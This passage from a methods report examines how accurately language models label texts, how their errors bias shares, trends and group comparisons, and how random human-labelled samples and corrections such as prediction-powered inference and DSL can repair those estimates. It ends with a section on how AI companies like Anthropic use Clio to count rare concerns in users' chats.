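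Even the better models fell short where the experts agreed most. The experts' kappa for singing was 0.92, while the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 of 0.75. F1 is never lower than kappa for the same yes-or-no labels, so the model's kappa would be no higher than 0.75. For dancing, the best model's F1 equalled the experts' kappa of 0.79. Goodall and colleagues also tested 115 other features, nearly all of which a single expert had labelled, and the best average F1 was 0.41. The best models exceeded 0.60 on things the excerpts usually state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, and stayed below 0.30 on things a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort.

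The texts and prompts probably explain much of the difference from the political science results. Half of the excerpts were longer than 650 words, and the models produced more false positives on longer ones. The prompts gave a brief definition of each feature rather than a codebook with examples. Short user comments should be easier to label, but a whole conversation with a chatbot can easily be as long as these excerpts.

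The scores of 97% to 99% on Haman's benchmark measure agreement with other models on clear cases, so they are not enough to show that a model's label can stand in for a trained coder's. Haman warns against reading them as proof that models match trained coding teams.

When a model and a human annotator disagree, the annotator is sometimes wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) describes a review of such disagreements, in which 10 of the 35 apparent errors by OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of the 31 by GPT-4o were the annotators' mistakes. The models were wrong in most of the disagreements, which is a reason not to treat every disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

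*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an inexpensive way to tell whether a model's errors come from a hard task or a weak model. Two new annotators, who took no part in making the gold standard, label a small sample with the same instructions as the model. Their error rate shows how well a competent newcomer can do. Using new annotators avoids the bias in comparing a model with coders whose own votes helped decide the correct answers.

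Their formula for dividing the model's errors between the task and the model is less convincing. It multiplies the model's error rate by the newcomers' share of the two error rates combined, and attributes the result to the task. If newcomers mislabel 10% of texts and the model mislabels 15%, the formula attributes 6 points (15 × 10/25) to the task and 9 to the model. But if both mislabel 10%, it still attributes half of the model's errors to the model, although the model did no worse than the newcomers. Reporting the two error rates side by side seems clearer.

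### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no result on whether a model can stand in for human coders, whereas comparing two agreement scores by eye leaves the researcher to decide how close is close enough. The procedure requires at least three people to label the same random sample, usually of 50 to 100 texts.

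1. Set one person aside. For each text, work out what share of the remaining people the model matched, and what share the person set aside matched.
2. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than what is left. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
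4. Repeat this for every person, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose three skilled coders and a model label 100 comments, and we compare the model with one of the coders on how well each matches the other two. They match equally well on 80 comments, the model does better on 8, and the coder does better on 12. The model therefore does at least as well as the coder on 0.88 of the comments, and the coder does at least as well as the model on 0.92. With an allowance of 0.15, the model has to beat 0.77, and it does so by a significant margin (*p* ≈ 0.008). With an allowance of 0.1, the margin is no longer significant (*p* ≈ 0.09). A model that is slightly worse than the coder can therefore pass the test, and whether it passes can depend on the size of the allowance. The allowance is largest when the human coders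 are experts.

The basic version of the test is a poor check on rare labels because ties count for both sides. If three coders agree perfectly on 100 comments, three of which are about safety, a program that labels everything "no concern" ties with the excluded coder on the other 97. It scores 0.97 against the coder's 1.00, so it passes easily even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for uneven labels, which a team looking for rare concerns would need.

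They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Five of the six models passed when labelling the sentiment that restaurant reviews expressed about things such as food and service.

A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), introduced in November, doesn't require the same people to have labelled every text. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this 300 times on resampled texts. A model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, replacing a person increases the human disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. The program that always answers "no concern" would fail, because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49, and when the coders never disagree, any drop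 in alpha is too large.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17. Part of the rise from 71 to 95 probably comes from giving each model up to five attempts on the same texts.

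Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. With the standard prompt, all 11 text models passed on restaurant reviews, where replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.72 to 0.79. None passed on a dataset named Loneliness, although its human labels had the highest alpha of any dataset, 0.90. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro there lowered alpha to 0.57, even though two of every three labels were still human. Ambiguity can't explain this failure, because the human coders agreed closely.

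One image dataset came with known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test picked out accurate models. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed, while all 36 less accurate combinations failed.

How much a pass means depends on the people in the comparison. If human alpha is below 0.1, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test can't detect mistakes that the people and the model share, and a pass can hide disagreement with a particular group. On a dataset of ratings of chatbot safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx raters.

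To learn whether a model can stand in for trained coders, a team has to test it against trained coders and report how well those coders agreed with each other. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts were often enough for such a test, but a random sample of that size would contain very few examples of a rare concern.

### Which individual labels to accept

A model that passes will still mislabel some texts, and a team will want to know which ones to check. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) measured the accuracy and stated confidence of 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, with up to 500 texts in each. They used the prompts from a 2023 benchmark, without labelled examples, adding only a request for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

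The table shows macro-F1 on eight of the tasks. The RoBERTa scores come from the 2023 benchmark, where the model was fine-tuned on labelled examples for each task.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative language | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.897 | 0.992 | 0.250 |
| Misinformation | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.816 | 0.500 |
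| Stance | 0.742 | 0.758 | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.361 | 0.333 |
| Politeness | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.639 | 0.581 | 0.758 | 0.333 |
| Toxicity prediction | 0.579 | 0.617 | 0.606 | 0.630 | 0.646 | 0.500 |
| Emotion | 0.482 | 0.565 | 0.619 | 0.535 | 0.716 | 0.167 |
| Implicit hate | 0.550 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.547 | 0.625 | 0.167 |
| Empathy | 0.314 | 0.271 | 0.304 | 0.273 | 0.716 | 0.333 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest median macro-F1 of the 19 models, 0.669, but scores varied much more between tasks than between leading models. RoBERTa still beat the best of the new models on nine of the 17 tasks that had a score from a fine-tuned model.

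The empathy task was to assign one of three labels to messages in peer-support conversations. None of the 19 prompted models did better than guessing. RoBERTa scored 0.716, so the human labels must follow a pattern that a small model can learn from examples. The annotators most likely applied rules that the prompt didn't convey. A team with a result like this should try a fuller codebook or add labelled examples before concluding that the model can't do the task.

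A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the labels are correct, so that about 90% of the labels given with a confidence of 0.9 are right. Ibrahim and Zaki measured the expected calibration error. They sorted labels into 15 bands of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of labels. For example, if a model gives half its labels with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 60% right, its error is the average of 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.10.

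This table gives each model's median over the 15 tasks in the researchers' main results. The last column is the accuracy of the accepted labels, averaged as a team moves from accepting only the most confident ones to accepting all of them. Unlike the other models, Jev is a "decision model", which TypeSafe released in September 2026. It chooses from the list of labels and gives a probability for each, but doesn't write text.

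| Model | Calibration error | Share of labels with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those labels | Average accuracy, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 0.259 | 0.862 | 0.783 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 0.192 | 0.953 | 0.796 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 0.376 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 0.742 | 0.797 | 0.795 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.801 |
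| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.759 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of at least 0.9 for 71% of texts but was right on only about 74% of those, so its scores overstate its accuracy. They can still help rank labels by how likely they are to be right, because its figure in the last column is as good as the Claude models'. A team can label a few hundred texts by hand, find the confidence above which the model's labels are accurate enough for the team's purpose, and use that as the cut-off.

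The confidence cut-off has to be checked again for each set of categories. On figurative language, 97.5% of Jev's labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. On empathy, 78% of Jev's labels had a confidence that high, but only 38% of those were correct.

### Sending doubtful texts to a stronger model

Confidence scores allow a cheap model to label most texts and a more expensive one to label the rest, which is called routing or a cascade. Jev labelled all 7,977 texts in the benchmark for $0.21, compared with $6.83 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $62.99 for Claude Fable 5.1. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and otherwise used Gemini 3.8 Flash's. This gave a median accuracy of 0.674, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone, at 56% of Gemini's cost.

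Routing improved accuracy slightly with a weaker partner. Jev and Claude Haiku 4.5 together reached 0.639, compared with 0.622 for Haiku alone, at 27% of Haiku's cost. This can happen because the two make different mistakes, and Jev labels only the texts where its confidence is highest. The researchers tried six cut-offs on the same texts they used for scoring, so the best results are probably a little optimistic.

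These cascades save money, but they still mislabel about a third of the texts on a typical task. Sending doubtful texts to trained coders would raise accuracy more. If Jev kept the 38% of labels it gave with at least 0.9 confidence, and people labelled the rest correctly, about 7% of all labels would still be wrong, and people would have to read more than 60% of the texts.

Routing can also miss the rare cases a team is looking for. In the invented set of 1,000 comments, the model labelled 16 of the 30 safety comments "no concern". If it gave those 16 labels with high confidence, no one would review them. A team should therefore have people check the doubtful labels and a random sample of the confident "no concern" ones.

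### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

If two or three models label comments without human coders, the labels they agree on are more reliable when the models make their mistakes independently. For models of a given accuracy, closer agreement means that they share more errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of comments. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of comments, and the shared answer is right 99% of the time. If they agree on 95% of comments, they must share most of their errors, and the shared answer is right only 92% of the time. If they agree on every comment, the shared answer is right 90% of the time, the same as with one model.

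Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on benchmark questions. Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors less than one might hope.

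Models can also differ widely from each other. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee* (2025), three models labelled the same answers with identical prompts. Llama put nearly every answer into two of the categories, while Olmo and Qwen were stricter. All three rarely used a third category, "resource", where raw agreement was high but kappa was low.

Model labels that nobody has checked against human labels still have some value. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) compares them to a dataset coded by a single expert, a common practice in many disciplines. Such labels may be right, but it is less clear that another coder or another sample would give the same result.

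Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. On the more reliable tasks, Nakamura and colleagues measured how evenly their 13 models split on each text, on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5. The average was 0.075 when the three students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were not. A score of 0.250 is about what two dissenting models out of 13 would produce. They recommend reading the texts the models disagree on, but only after labelling a small random sample by hand. The random sample is necessary because reading only the disagreements would miss texts that every model gets wrong in the same way.

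### What prompts and repeated runs change

Changing the prompt style seldom makes a poor labeller acceptable. In tests by Omar and colleagues, models passed in 37.3% of pairings with a plain prompt, and in 35.3% with either a few labelled examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Taking the majority answer from the three kinds of prompt raised the pass rate to 41.3%. An automatic method for improving prompts, tested only on open-weight models, didn't help.

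Examples helped more with the older models that Calderon and colleagues tested. When models rated the quality of summaries from 1 to 5, none passed with a plain prompt, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually beat at least half of the annotators after seeing four examples. The examples seem to have shown the models how high or low people tended to rate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered performance in 45% of cases.

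Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit classification rules in the prompt improved agreement with people, while additions such as giving the model a role contributed little. For most of their models, small changes in the prompt also altered more labels on texts the students disagreed on than on texts they agreed on. A label that changes when someone rephrases the prompt is therefore a good candidate for human review.

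Repeating the same prompt mainly removes random variation, and a model that misapplies a category will usually do so on every run. Goodall and colleagues ran four models ten times on each ritual and took each model's most common answer, which raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02 for most models.

Agreement between runs is a weak guide to whether a label is correct. Labels on which more than 90% of the runs agreed were right 81% of the time, compared with 68% when no more than half agreed. About 84% of the correct answers in that dataset were "absent", so always answering "absent" would have been slightly more accurate than even the high-agreement labels. Agreement was more strongly correlated with correctness for the stronger models (0.36 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek V3.1) than for Llama 3.2 (about 0).

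A model that isn't good enough has up to a 5% chance of passing a pass-or-fail test each time, so a team that tests ten prompts on the same texts and reports the best one has a much higher chance of a false pass. The team should choose the prompt on its development texts and run the test once, on texts it hasn't used before.

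## What happens to percentages and comparisons computed from model labels?

Studies and company dashboards usually show percentages, trends or differences between groups rather than individual labels. These figures can be badly wrong even when the model labels most texts correctly. In the 1,000 invented comments, the model labelled 2.4% "safety", close to the true share of 3%, although its recall was 0.40 and its false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) was 12/970, or 1.24%.

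Now suppose the team runs the same model on 100,000 comments, of which 0.3% are about safety. The model finds 120 of the 300 safety comments and raises about 1,233 false alarms. It therefore labels 1.35% of the comments "safety", four and a half times the true share, and its precision is only 9%, as calculated earlier. The formula for the share is:

model's share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

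Missed safety comments lower the share of comments that the model labels as safety, and false alarms raise it. With these error rates, the two effects cancel only when the true share is about 2%. The model undercounts safety comments when the true share is higher than that and overcounts them when it is lower.

False alarms can also hide a change. If safety concerns doubled from 0.3% to 0.6% of comments, the share the model labels "safety" would rise only from 1.35% to 1.47%. If no comments raised safety concerns, the model would still label 1.24% of them "safety".

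### Right in total, wrong in comparison

When a model has the same error rates in two groups or periods, it shrinks the measured difference between them. As with the automated judges that Collot and colleagues tested, the measured difference is the true one multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. Here this factor is 0.39, so the model would show the right group as higher but understate the gap by 61%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, warns that a researcher trying to show that a difference is too small to matter can succeed just because labelling errors have shrunk it.

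Labelling errors distort comparisons more when the error rates differ between groups. A dataset might have 5,000 comments from phone users and 5,000 from desktop users, with 100 safety comments in each group. If the model misses 60 of the phone users' safety comments and raises 10 false alarms, it labels 50 phone comments "safety". If it misses 10 of the desktop users' safety comments and raises 60 false alarms, it labels 150 desktop comments "safety". The total of 200 is correct, but desktop users appear to raise safety three times as often as phone users, when both groups raise it equally often.

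A more accurate labeller can give a worse estimate. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to estimate how much a drug raises the odds of a side effect. The true coefficient was 1.0. A labeller that was right on 85% of records, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was right on 93.6% of records but gave 0.37, because it missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and only 1% in untreated patients. A third was right on 93.8% but gave 1.43, because it missed more side effects in the untreated group.

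*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports a trend that reversed when a model replaced human raters, in a study of 1.25 million comments on news articles. By the crowd raters' majority vote, the share of comments labelled toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply. When Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the same comments, the share rose by 0.93 points per level.

Haiku's false alarms increase with thread depth because it is more likely to flag comments that contain the word "you". People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they write "you" more often. Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they"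 instead of "you".

Yue and Vance also rewrote "you" in the third person and changed nothing else, which removed two-thirds of the false rise. That result is hard to explain by hostility that the crowd raters missed, though they may have missed some because they saw each comment without the one it answered.

A high agreement score doesn't rule out this kind of error, because it pools comments from every depth. Yue and Vance proved that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flagged as many comments as the crowd could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. As a more direct check, they suggest computing the trend only on texts that people have placed outside the class. Every flag on those texts is a false alarm, so any trend in the flags comes from the labeller.

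### Correcting a share with known error rates

The oldest repair, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for the model's share to recover the true one:

true share = (model's share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the 100,000 comments, this gives (0.01353 − 0.01237) / (0.40 − 0.01237) = 0.0030, which is the correct 0.3%.

The answer is exact only because the example uses the true error rates. In practice, the team would have to estimate those rates from labelled comments, and the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Twelve false alarms among 970 comments are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.7% to 2.1%. The corrected share is 1.6% at the low end of that range and about −2%, which is impossible, at the high end.

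Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used GPT-5.4 to estimate how often pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. The model had wrongly labelled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so the researchers treated any share below 3.2% as zero. With so few pairs, the real false-alarm rate could be between about 1% and 9%.

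Replacing negative estimates with zero also makes the average estimate too high, because the overestimates remain. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the correction overestimated prevalence when 5% of people or fewer had antibodies and the test's specificity was 95% or lower.

The correction is also useless when a model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of chatbot conversations that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. It flagged nothing in one batch, and no formula can estimate from that zero how many faults it missed.

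A more common problem is that the error rates change from one collection to the next. Suppose the team applies its correction to a forum about crime novels, where the true share is still 0.3% but the false-alarm rate is 2% instead of 1.24%. The model labels 2.1% of the comments "safety", and the correction raises that to 2.3%, further from the true share. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the corrected share would be −0.3%.

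Comparisons are even easier to distort. The standard correction assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to depth, so it treats the whole of the false rise in toxicity in Haiku's labels as a real rise that the errors have shrunk. Yue and Vance found that the correction more than doubled the rise, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a related shortcut, in which researchers measure a labeller's error rates once and reuse them for several groups. The labellers were models that judged whether other models had answered exam questions correctly. For one labeller, recall minus false-alarm rate was 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on those from Gemma 3. In the case study, reusing one set of error rates led to a confident estimate that the wrong model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates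 separately for each group, though this removes much of the shortcut's saving.

### Adding a random sample of human labels

A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the same collection and measure the model's error in the share directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use this estimate:

true share ≈ model's share in the full collection − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

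For example, suppose a model labels 6.5% of 100,000 comments "cost". In a random sample of 1,000, it gives 6.2% that label and people give it to 7.0%. The model is 0.8 points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 7.3%. This works on average however biased the model is, because its labels have the same bias in a random sample, on average, as in the whole collection. The correction doesn't require knowing the model's recall or false-alarm rate.

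The benefit over using the 1,000 human labels alone is a narrower confidence interval. If the model makes the same mistakes on "cost" as in the original confusion matrix, the 95% interval extends 1.4 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.6 points for the human labels alone.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies both of the model's shares by a number, λ, that reflects how closely the model's labels match the human ones. Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. For "cost", the best λ is about 0.6, which narrows the interval to 1.3 points and makes the estimate from 1,000 human labels as precise as one from about 1,500 without the model.

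Design-based supervised learning (DSL), from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the same idea to each text. It first uses the human-labelled texts to learn how to predict a human label from the model's label and other information. It makes each text's prediction without using that text's own human label. It then gives every text a corrected value:

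corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

The second term applies only to texts that people have labelled. Suppose people label 100 of 10,000 comments at random, so each has a 1% chance of selection. If the model predicts 0 for one of them and the human label is 1, its corrected value is 0 + 1/0.01 = 100. The value is so large because this comment stands in for about 100 comments on which the model probably made the same mistake. The researchers then use the corrected values in place of labels in an ordinary regression, for example to estimate how safety concerns vary with the user's age or the date. Prediction-powered inference can handle regressions too.

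DSL requires researchers to know each text's chance of being selected for labelling by hand, and every chance must be above zero. The chances can differ, so a team can label more of the texts it cares about, as long as it records how it chose them. Texts that someone picked because they looked interesting don't meet the requirement, because their chances of selection are unknown.

Egami and colleagues show that a correction is needed even with a good model. In one simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of each class in 17 benchmark tasks, using an older open model and 100 human labels per task. On the misinformation task, the model labelled 78% of texts correctly, but the share estimated from its labels was off by 9 points, and the confidence intervals almost never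 contained the true share. DSL removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

DSL was modestly more accurate than the 100 human labels alone. For misinformation, the typical error was 4.3 points with DSL and 5.0 with only the human labels. For hate speech, where the model was right only 36% of the time, the errors were 3.6 and 3.7 points. When a model is bad, these methods protect the study from its errors but can get little information from its labels.

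### What the sample costs when the class is rare

If 0.3% of comments are about safety, a random sample of 1,000 would contain three on average, with a one-in-20 chance of containing none. The table shows roughly how many random comments people would have to label to estimate that share to within 0.1 percentage points (0.2% to 0.4%) with 95% confidence, assuming a very large collection and the error rates from the example.

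| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 330,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 54,000 |
| Human labels alone | 11,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 11,100 |
| Human labels, with extra sampling of flagged comments | 8,100 |

The first two methods are much worse than ignoring the model. The model's false alarms outnumber the real safety comments by about four to one, so correcting for them adds more uncertainty than the model's labels remove. The best λ is about 0.09, so the method almost discards the model's labels and needs only 3% fewer human labels.

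The method in the last row uses the model to choose comments for people to label. They label about 680 that the model flagged and about 7,400 that it didn't, then weight each group by its size. Most of the labelled comments are unflagged because 60% of the safety comments are in that group, where fewer than one comment in 500 is about safety. A model with higher recall would reduce the labelling far more than a better formula would.

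Yue and Vance extend targeted sampling with Threadsafe, a method that chooses the comments that affect a trend most and are hardest to predict. In their simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, its confidence intervals were about three-quarters as wide as DSL's. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. But toxic comments made up 7.6% of that collection, so a class at 0.3% would need many more labels.

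All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If coders wrongly put one in 1,000 ordinary comments under "safety", they would raise the estimate from 0.3% to 0.4%, and labelling more comments wouldn't reduce that error. For a class this rare, a second person should check every comment that the first puts in it, along with a sample of the rest.

### Texts with no single right label

Some comments could reasonably go in either category even after the team has improved its codebook. The corrections above would treat one person's choice on such a comment as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds:

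- lower bound = share of texts that clearly belong in the class
- upper bound = lower bound + share of ambiguous texts

If 25 of 1,000 comments are clearly about safety and another 40 could go either way, the share about safety is between 2.5% and 6.5%. This range is not a confidence interval. Labelling more comments won't narrow it, but a clearer codebook might.

Researchers can look for ambiguous texts without reading the whole collection. Several models label every text, and their disagreement gives a first guess at which texts are ambiguous. People then judge a random sample for ambiguity, and the researchers use those judgments to correct the guesses with the same formula that DSL uses for labels. Nakamura and colleagues advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever someone could defend another label, because missing ambiguous texts makes the range too narrow. The basic version of their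 method assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, but they relax this assumption in an appendix.

For rare classes, the range can be too wide to be useful. If 0.2% of comments are clearly about safety and another 1% are ambiguous, the range runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, so the upper bound is six times the lower one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread.

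A fixed rule for ambiguous comments can support a conclusion about a trend even when the level remains uncertain. Suppose the range moves from 2.5–6.5% in one month to 3.5–7.5% in the next. The true share could have fallen by as much as 3 points or risen by as much as 5, but those extremes require the team to count ambiguous comments as safety concerns in one month and not in the other. If it counts all of them or none of them in both months, the share rises by 1 point.

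### How often conclusions change

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how labelling errors affect findings. It covers 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, producing 13 million labels. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4o, and none is current.

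They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a label was in two groups of texts. For example, they tested whether tweets containing "Trump" were more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion at the usual 5% significance level.

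| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk is the average of the rate of false findings when the human labels show no difference and the rate of missed or reversed findings when they do, not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. A program that always concluded "no difference" would have a risk of 50%, and the smallest models did no better.

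Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance cut-off, but they also occurred far from it. Better labelling helped, but one task had cases with a weighted F1 of 0.93 and a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Neither high agreement among the human annotators nor passing the alternative annotator test predicted a low risk.

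Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether by accident or on purpose. In 94% of cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, some would do so by chance, but a dishonest researcher could also try that many and report only one. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt in advance and publish every combination they try.

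In a blog post, *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card objects that human labels are not always better than a strong model's, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the original data. Card also objects that about half of the hypotheses were artificial, and many of those split texts by whether they contained a certain word. The word itself could influence the model's label, which makes a false difference more likely. Card would have liked more random splits, where any real difference is due to chance and a false finding is easy to recognise.

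These objections weaken the 31% as an estimate of how often published studies are wrong. The human result also comes from only a sample, yet a difference that just misses significance with human labels and just reaches it with model labels counts as an error. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for it. On the other hand, they removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the models look better than they would in practice. Card accepts the main finding that estimates vary widely with the choice of model, even among fairly accurate ones.

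Replacing some model labels with human ones left false findings at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference has people label the texts a model is most likely to get wrong, then adjusts for that selection. It reduced false findings to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrected analyses missed real differences more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using a random sample of 1,000 human labels and no model had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

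Card finds it puzzling that DSL did slightly worse than the same number of human labels alone, since in theory it should usually do better. A study by Yang, Xu and others, which Card discusses, also found that DSL needed about 800 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile in most cases. DSL may struggle with fewer labels partly because it has to learn its predictions from those same labels, which adds noise, while a model that agrees only loosely with human coders adds little information to offset that noise. The small gains in the tests by Egami and colleagues fit this explanation.

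Newer work has found the same sensitivity to the choice of model in real studies. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American pupils, in which trained raters had scored the pupils' essays. The programme's estimated effect on social studies writing was 0.44 with the human scores, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models were used as raters. The model whose scores correlated most closely with the human ones did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

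They also reanalysed a study of Russian state television, which had found that the news linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Some models reproduced this result, but two of the eight reversed it. One of these, Gemma 3 27B, disagreed with GPT-OSS-120B on half of the news items, so at least one of them must have disagreed with the original human labels on at least a quarter of the items. Checking the models against a small labelled sample would probably have revealed this.

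Rerunning an analysis with several models is an easy way to find results that depend on the choice of model. A result that holds across all the models could still be wrong if they share a bias. For example, all seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged too many comments containing "you".

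## How do AI companies count rare concerns in their users' chats?

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), reports that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. A person who labelled one message every ten seconds without a break would need about 5,700 years to label one week's messages. Privacy is another reason to use a model, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts and don't expect staff to read what they write. Companies therefore have a model label the chats and show researchers only totals and summaries. This makes the labels hard to check, because checking them requires reading the chats.

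### How Clio works

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built a tool called Clio to study chats without having people read millions of them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for without revealing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, outlines the main stages:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
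2. A program groups similar answers into clusters and drops those with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
3. A model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
4. A model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains details such as names.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clustering can reveal concerns that nobody thought to put in a codebook, but it is a poor way to count rare ones. If 120 conversations raise the same worry and the program splits them into three clusters of 40, a minimum cluster size of 50 excludes all three from the results. To count something rare, Anthropic's researchers instead ask a model to give each conversation a label from a fixed list. They use clusters to describe what the labelled conversations have in common.

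### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

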